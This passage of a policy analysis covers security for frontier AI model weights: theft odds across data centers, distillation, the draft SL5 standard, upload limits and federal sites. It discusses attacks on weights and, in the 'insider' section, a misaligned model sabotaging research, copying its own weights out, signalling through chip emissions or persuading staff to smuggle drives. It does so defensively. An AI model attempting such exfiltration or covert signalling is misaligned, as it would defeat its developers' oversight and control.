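Now suppose that the developer moves one of the sites to a heavily guarded federal location, cutting the risk there from 2% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one theft becomes 1 − 0.98¹⁹ × 0.999, or 31.9%, which is only 1.3 percentage points lower than before.

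| Change | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None: 20 sites at 2% each | 33.2% |
| Cut one site to 0.1% | 31.9% |
| Halve the risk at every site, to 1% | 18.2% |
| Keep the weights at only 10 sites, at 2% each | 18.3% |
| Cut 16 of the 20 sites to 0.1% | 9.2% |

Modest security improvements at every site that holds the weights protect them far more than near-perfect security at one site. Holding the weights at fewer sites also helps far more, although the remaining sites would need more chips to serve the same customers. A government that wanted to use secure land to protect the weights would have to house most of the network there, not just one flagship data center.

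Attackers may also change their targets. CSIS expects that as national laboratories become harder to break into, adversaries will have more reason to attack the labs' less secure partners. In the example, if guarding one site raised the risk at each of the other 19 from 2% to only 2.1%, the whole gain would disappear.

### When the sites share software and passwords

Real sites are not independent, because a developer tends to install the same serving software everywhere and one administrator's account may work at many sites. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software, or steals that account, could reach all of them at once.

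Suppose that half of each site's 2% risk comes from a weakness all the sites share and half from local ones, such as a careless guard or a dishonest technician. The chance of at least one theft is then about 19%, because the shared weakness counts once instead of 20 times. The 33.2% figure is therefore too high if each site's own risk really is 2%. But the guarded site's risk would also be higher than the 0.1% in the first calculation. Fences and guards could cut its local risk from 1% to 0.1%, but the 1% shared risk would remain, for a total of about 1.1%.

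If all the risk came from the shared weakness, the chance of theft would be only 2%, and guarding one building would not lower it. To do that, the developer would have to fix the shared software or stop using the same credentials everywhere.

Sharing can also make each site more vulnerable than it would be alone. An attacker might steal a password at a poorly run site and use it to get into a better-run one. CSIS warns of breaches spreading between sites in this way in its analysis of the laboratories' AI partnerships, where data may pass through many organizations with uneven security. Giving the secure site its own administrators and credentials would limit the damage but make the network more expensive to run.

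### Copying a public model through its answers

Once a model is public, a rival can also distill it without attacking any site. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The same month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee. Both companies were describing competitors, and outsiders can't easily check their figures.

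This copies capability without taking the weights. If each answer averaged 4,000 bytes, 16 million answers would total 64 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of a two-terabyte model, and all of it would look like ordinary customer traffic. Guards at the data center can't prevent this because the answers go out through the normal service, so the developer has to spot suspicious accounts. A model that outsiders can't query is safe from this kind of copying, which is one reason to pay special attention to models before their release.

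### Before release, one site can hold every copy

A secure site is most valuable when no other site has the weights. The table repeats the earlier calculation for fewer sites, again with the risk at one of them reduced from 2% to 0.1%.

| Sites with the weights | Chance of a theft before | Chance of a theft after | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 47% |
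| 5 | 9.6% | 7.9% | 18% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 31.9% | 4% |

A new model may be at only one or two sites while the developer is training and testing it. A thief also has the most to gain during this period, because a rival can't get the same ability by opening an account. CSIS counts unreleased weights among the high-value targets for countries with fewer AI chips.

A company's internal models can be much more capable than the ones it sells. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reported that the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger took an unsolved problem to OpenAI in January 2026. The public model, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, proposed an answer, and an in-house model then proved it correct after running for 12 hours. Someone who stole the in-house model's weights would have had a capability that OpenAI did not sell to customers.

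For recent models, the known part of this period lasts from a few weeks to a few months. OpenAI publicly discussed Astra's risks on August 7, 2026, 27 days before it began releasing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was first released to a limited group. From June 26, only about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration could use it, and OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). An executive order in June had set up a voluntary federal review of up to 30 days before a model's public release.

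The full period is longer than these dates suggest, because developers rarely say when they finished training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final model. A developer that often replaces its models will also have another unreleased one soon after each launch. A single secure site could therefore protect each model in turn during the months when its theft would do the most damage. It could protect a model that was never released for as long as that model stayed in use.

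Keeping every copy of a model's weights inside one closely watched data center would also make the model's use easier to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that monitoring all uses of a model is hard because the monitor has to know about every copy.

But the developer would have to do the training and testing at the secure site. Moving a finished model there would achieve little if checkpoints stayed on the training cluster or researchers kept copies on their own machines. Thiergart expects developers to remove weights from laptops over time. She also thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade all the leading engineers to "move to the desert". If they stayed where they are, they would have to work with the model over a connection that doesn't let them copy the weights.

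The secure site also needs its own administrator logins. Suppose it holds the only copy of an unreleased model but accepts the same logins as the company's 19 other sites. If every theft at those sites involved a stolen login that also worked at the secure one, the yearly risk of the unreleased model being stolen would be 31.9% instead of 0.1%.

Widespread use inside the company can weaken the protection of a secure site before any customer has access to the model. If thousands of employees rely on the model for programming and research, the developer may need more chips than the site has. It would then have to either limit internal use or run more copies elsewhere.

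When the developer releases a model, it has to send the weights out to the sites that will serve customers. If it used a permanent fast connection, a thief could use that connection too. The developer could instead send the weights out on encrypted drives with armed couriers, as OpenAI did to bring weights into Los Alamos. Supplying 20 sites would take 20 deliveries for each new version of the model.

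## What the draft SL5 standard asks of a site

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to specify in detail how an AI developer could defend against the most capable states. Its rules on vetting staff, inspecting hardware and carrying model weights between sites on encrypted drives are part of a larger design for the network, the building and the chips. Federal land could supply only a small part of that design.

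### Who wrote it and what it leaves out

The SL5 Task Force is a private non-profit effort that started in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists its small team, which includes IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and a machine security lead named only as "Guy". About 100 technical people contributed, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center companies. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but add that those named do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

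The draft SL5 standard, version 0.1, is voluntary. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and a vetted staff, so a site that met all of it would still fall short of SL5. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, which means it lists what SL5 would add to or change in that catalog. The complete standard is meant to build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified data.

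The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant mainly for developers whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to be worth more for work inside the company than as a product for customers. The design suits internal use much better than a public chatbot.

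### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can still cover several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, if encrypted lines link them and every building meets the same physical rules. Traffic on each line has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it.

The weight enclaves, groups of machines that can read the weights directly, are inside this network. Developers train, run and fine-tune the model there and study its inner workings. All code has to pass testing and carry a digital signature before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively inside one. Researchers work in the less restricted outer network and send requests to the model across the boundary. AI models that run research experiments also do so in the outer network,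 in confined environments with few privileges.

If a remote intruder took over an administrator's account and tried to run a program that copies the weights, the chips should refuse because the program has no valid signature. A known gap is that the intruder could run a series of small, individually approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft SL5 standard calls this a composition attack, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The draft's two possible remedies are firmware that accepts only approved sequences and larger blocks of code verified as a whole.

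Each enclave has to fit in one facility. A developer can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly over a network, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers a two-terabyte drive in five hours moves data about as fast as a 0.9-gigabit connection. But the delay is a problem for training one model across several enclaves, because chips that train a model together exchange updates constantly.

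That rule conflicts with current practice. Guo and Tomlinson describe how developers spread training over several data centers to get around the power and cooling limits of a single one, and how Microsoft links such sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables. The SL5 draft might make this impossible. It raises the idea of training at separate sites that exchange updates once a day on storage drives, but calls this speculative.

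A federal site with enough land and power for an entire training run could help by letting the developer keep the enclave in one place. The 1-gigawatt data center that Amentum hopes to build at Savannah River might be large enough for some models. A private campus of the same size would work equally well, since this benefit doesn't depend on guards.

### Capping what can leave the enclave

The limit on outbound data is there in case the design's other protections fail. A hardware device at the enclave's boundary caps how many bits can leave per second, whatever they contain. The limit should therefore work even if an intruder controls every machine inside the enclave and nobody has noticed.

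Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The text a model writes is small compared with its weights, so a cap on uploads might leave room for normal use and still make stealing the weights too slow to be practical. A cap is also simpler to enforce than most defenses against skilled attackers. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures already include limits of this kind.

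If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is L bytes per second, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs S/L seconds to steal them. The table applies this to a two-terabyte model.

| Outbound rate | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days |
| 3.2 megabits per second | 58 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 0.5 megabits per second | About a year |

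A year may be long enough, since by then the developer will probably have a better model. But half a megabit per second carries only about 16,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, enough for about 320 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A research company could perhaps work within that limit if it moved its most data-intensive programs inside the enclave and sent out only their results. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the strongest model could plan experiments for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

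The draft SL5 standard leaves each developer to set its own limit on outbound data, and lists the right threshold among its open questions. It also states that the method assumes the weights are much larger than everything that has to leave. Where that is false, the developer needs some other control.

### Why a public service breaks the limit

It may well be false for a popular chatbot. Suppose a service produces a million tokens per second. At four bytes each, that is 4 megabytes per second, or 32 megabits. If the limit were lower than this, customers would stop receiving answers. An attacker who controlled the entire flow could send out two terabytes in 5.8 days.

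Customers would notice if they received pieces of a stolen model instead of answers, so a careful thief would use only a share of the traffic. The theft would take 58 days using a tenth of the traffic and about 19 months using a hundredth. The limit is then no longer a guarantee, because the share a thief would risk using depends on how well the operator monitors the traffic.

The operator can also send less data. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If nine tokens in ten are reasoning and the enclave keeps them, the flow falls to 3.2 megabits per second and stealing all the weights takes 58 days. Compression helps further (see *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post accompanying a paper by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors). Ordinary text is repetitive, so it compresses well. If the operator compressed the answers to a fifth of their size, it could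 also cut the limit to a fifth, and the theft would take about 290 days.

Spreading the service over 20 sites slows a thief who gets into only one of them. Each site carries a twentieth of the original traffic, so the theft takes 116 days instead of 5.8. But a thief who gets into all 20, perhaps through a flaw in software the sites share, can take a different part of the model from each and still finish in 5.8 days.

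Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict with a network that has no publicly accessible systems and supports only internal deployment. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart had asked whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5 or whether everything would have to be closed. A commercial tenant at Oak Ridge or Savannah River that served customers over the internet could adopt many of the draft's controls, but not the air gap that the others rely on.

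Where a strict upload limit is practical, it makes the site's physical security more important. A reader's review of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) praised such limits because they can slow network theft so much that an attacker has to try physical theft instead, which a fence makes harder.

### Rooms built to intelligence rules

The physical requirements come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. Thiergart and colleagues apply some of its rules to Red Zones, their term for areas containing any equipment with network access to the protected models. Which rules apply depends on whether a developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research ideas.

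The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone have to form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops a second person from slipping in behind the first. All equipment connects by cable, and builders have to design shielding against radio emissions into the structure. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the Red Zone run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. Government rules for such rooms usually require this only for unencrypted traffic.

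The machines that handle the weights also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, over a wide range of frequencies. In open space, a listener would have to move from 10 meters away to 1,000 kilometers away to lose as much signal through distance alone. The distance available on a 450-acre lease at Savannah River would weaken the signal by only about 37 decibels.

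The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels. If the standard ends up accepting a lower figure for isolated buildings, a large site could save its tenant money on shielding. But distance wouldn't help against a receiver hidden inside the building, and the racks are meant partly to protect one part of a building from another.

ICD 705 allows guards 5 minutes to respond to an alarm where sensitive material is out in the open, and 15 where staff have locked it in approved containers. Running servers can't go into a safe, so the shorter time presumably applies to a data center. Even that is tight, because the burglar in the earlier example needed 5 minutes after breaking the outer door, and guards who took the full 5 minutes would arrive as he was leaving. At Y-12 in 2012, a guard took about 20 minutes to respond.

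Only staff in the highest of the draft's five tiers may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers, needs a continuous escort from the top tier. These rules would be expensive in a large AI data center, where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If one repair an hour kept two people busy around the clock, the site would need at least nine full-time top-tier staff for that job alone.

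Repair staff fall under the same tier as the custodians of the weights, so staffing repairs enlarges a group that is meant to stay small. An operator could wait and repair broken machines in batches, but their chips would sit idle in the meantime. Technicians from a lower tier could also do the repairs under escort, but the escort has to understand the work, and Microsoft's digital escorts often did not understand the work they supervised.

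### Whether physical security is the foundation

Thiergart and colleagues write that physical security "forms the foundation for all other SL5 protections". There is a good argument for this, since the electronic controls depend on nobody having tampered with the equipment. Someone left alone with it could run a cable around the outbound limiter, replace an encryption device, or fit the kind of interposer that defeated confidential computing in 2025.

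But the draft SL5 standard makes equally sweeping claims about other layers. It says that firmware "implements all other security mechanisms" and that a hardware backdoor from the factory could bypass all of them. These claims are also right, and the network deserves a similar one, as the 2025 breach of NNSA showed. If every one of these layers is necessary, calling one the "foundation" doesn't help a site decide where to spend its next dollar. That depends on which route is currently easiest for an attacker.

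The draft also centers on securing a room rather than a tract of land. It lists perimeter fencing among several outer layers that a facility "may include", and notes that such layers should inform the choice of site. A Red Zone can be on an upper floor in a city if its construction is good enough. Three of the draft's roughly 40 specific controls fall under physical and environmental protection, and they cover escorts, entrance doors and emissions. A developer could follow all of these provisions without building on or near a military base.

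### What federal land supplies

The table sorts the main requirements by who can meet them. Some of the judgments depend on lease terms that the agencies have not settled.

| Requirement | Who can meet it | What federal land changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and controlled areas around the building | Landlord or tenant | Already there on a guarded reservation, but not at Oak Ridge's two areas |
| Armed response within 5 minutes | Landlord or tenant | Much cheaper if the landlord's guards answer the tenant's alarms |
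| One facility large enough for an enclave | Whoever has land and power | Helps, as a large private campus would |
| Government vetting, accreditation and encryption equipment | Federal agencies | Perhaps easier to arrange, though possible elsewhere |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Builder | Distance might allow lighter shielding |
| Air gap, signed code and outbound limit | Operator and developer | Nothing |
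| Staff tiers and two-person access | Operator and developer | Nothing |
| Chips that resist tampering and shut out the host computer | Chip makers | Nothing |
| Reliable detection of malicious data | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| New legal powers to vet private employees | Legislators | Nothing |

The response time is the most valuable item in the upper half. A company can hire armed guards, but it would struggle to quickly match an established force with its own radios, vehicles and training. A tenant at Oak Ridge would have to negotiate for this advantage.

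In several places, the draft specifies a private substitute for something that requires government cooperation. For instance, it specifies commercial encryption devices but notes that government bodies and their contractors can get devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard. A federal program for trusted chip production is likewise open only to companies that work for the government. Renting land from an agency does not in itself make a company its contractor, so a tenant at Oak Ridge might not qualify, even though a developer with a defense contract and a private building might.

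Accreditation could be the most useful thing a government landlord offers. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief or site manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the rules. The draft SL5 standard asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Y-12's reliance on contractors' self-assessments suggests it might not. An agency that inspected its tenant's rooms and tested the guards without warning would correct this weakness. The Energy Department could do this at Oak Ridge, where it has the right to review security.

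Location can also affect vetting, though more because of state law than federal ownership. The draft names California and Illinois as states whose privacy laws may restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff. Technicians in Tennessee or South Carolina would work under different laws, but California law would still apply to researchers who connected from San Francisco.

### When the model is the insider

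Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model whose aims differ from its developer's as a distinct form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. They say the defenses against such models overlap heavily with those against foreign states, and version 0.1 of the draft contains no measures specific to these models.

Some of the draft SL5 standard's protections against spies also constrain the model. The limit on outbound data applies equally whether a spy or the model is sending it. Signed code keeps a model from running its own programs inside the enclave, and its experiments run in confined environments outside. The draft standard also raises the possibility that an advanced model could vary its computations so that a chip's radio emissions carried a message, which is another reason for shielded racks.

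A fence would not stop a model from leaving through the network. Guards might help if the model persuaded a person to carry a drive out, because exit searches and the two-person rule would apply to that person as they do to any insider. Thiergart said in *Security* that she thinks no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

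### Open questions and practical objections

Besides the adequacy of private vetting, the draft SL5 standard identifies two uncertainties with large consequences. One is whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, the drives will have to carry every large transfer.

Researchers on the closed network still need training data, code and documents from outside, and an attacker could hide something harmful in them, such as data that teaches a model to misbehave on a certain cue. The draft SL5 standard calls for all of this material to pass through a staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. The draft acknowledges that even the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers. An air-gapped site would still have this weakness, however heavily the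 land around it was guarded.

Thiergart herself has raised some of the objections to the design's practicality. In *Security* she said that the strict compartments typical of secret government programs would make AI companies too unproductive, that government clearances take too long, and that the industry has no time to switch to a staff of US citizens. The draft's private staff tiers address some of these concerns. But the draft doesn't estimate how much the resulting design would cost or how much slower research would be when nobody can experiment interactively inside an enclave, and companies that compete on speed will want both estimates before they commit.

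RAND's design, for facilities that organizations could build today, includes only the features needed to run a trained model and relies on mathematical proofs to check the critical components. The SL5 draft, by contrast, is meant to preserve research and training, so it depends on chip features that vendors don't yet supply. For a federal site that opens within two or three years, RAND's approach looks more achievable, if the tenant only wants to run finished models for a few government users. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes first, and neither plan has been proven in a working AI data center.

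Some decisions have to be made before the chips arrive. The tenants on federal land have not built yet, so an agency that wanted to keep SL5 possible could require shielding and continuous walls now and leave the other requirements for later.

### How NIST's draft compares

NIST's draft guidance, SP 800-239, is more official than the SL5 draft but much less ambitious. Guo and Tomlinson published it on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. No later version of either draft seems to have appeared.

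They divide an AI data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and assume that customers connect to it. Their key control point is the AI gateway, the system that receives users' requests and passes them to the right servers. They recommend that operators log requests and answers there, check every user and device continuously, and require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. The SL5 draft focuses on operations that touch the weights, and requires two people for them.

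Both documents raise several of the same concerns, including AI agents as insiders and the connections between training sites. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic between sites, while the SL5 draft goes further and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. The NIST document suggests no figure for outbound limits, saying only that gateways at some high-security data centers "can be rate-limited". It also doesn't define how strong an attacker the data center should withstand.

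The draft SL5 standard doesn't cover the site itself, so a landlord can't use it to work out what a secure site should have. Older standards don't help much with the building either. The Foundation for American Innovation found that they rarely require enough control of emissions outside classified settings.

NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft puts more of the burden on data center operators than on model owners. On federal land, the operator may be a contractor such as Amentum, which does not control copies of the model that the developer keeps elsewhere.

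The Energy Department says that the security plan at Oak Ridge will be based on existing standards, and neither draft is a finished standard yet. The department could still write individual controls into the plan. A lease could set a numerical limit on outbound data, require a 5-minute alarm response and give the government the right to accredit the server rooms, each in a sentence or two.
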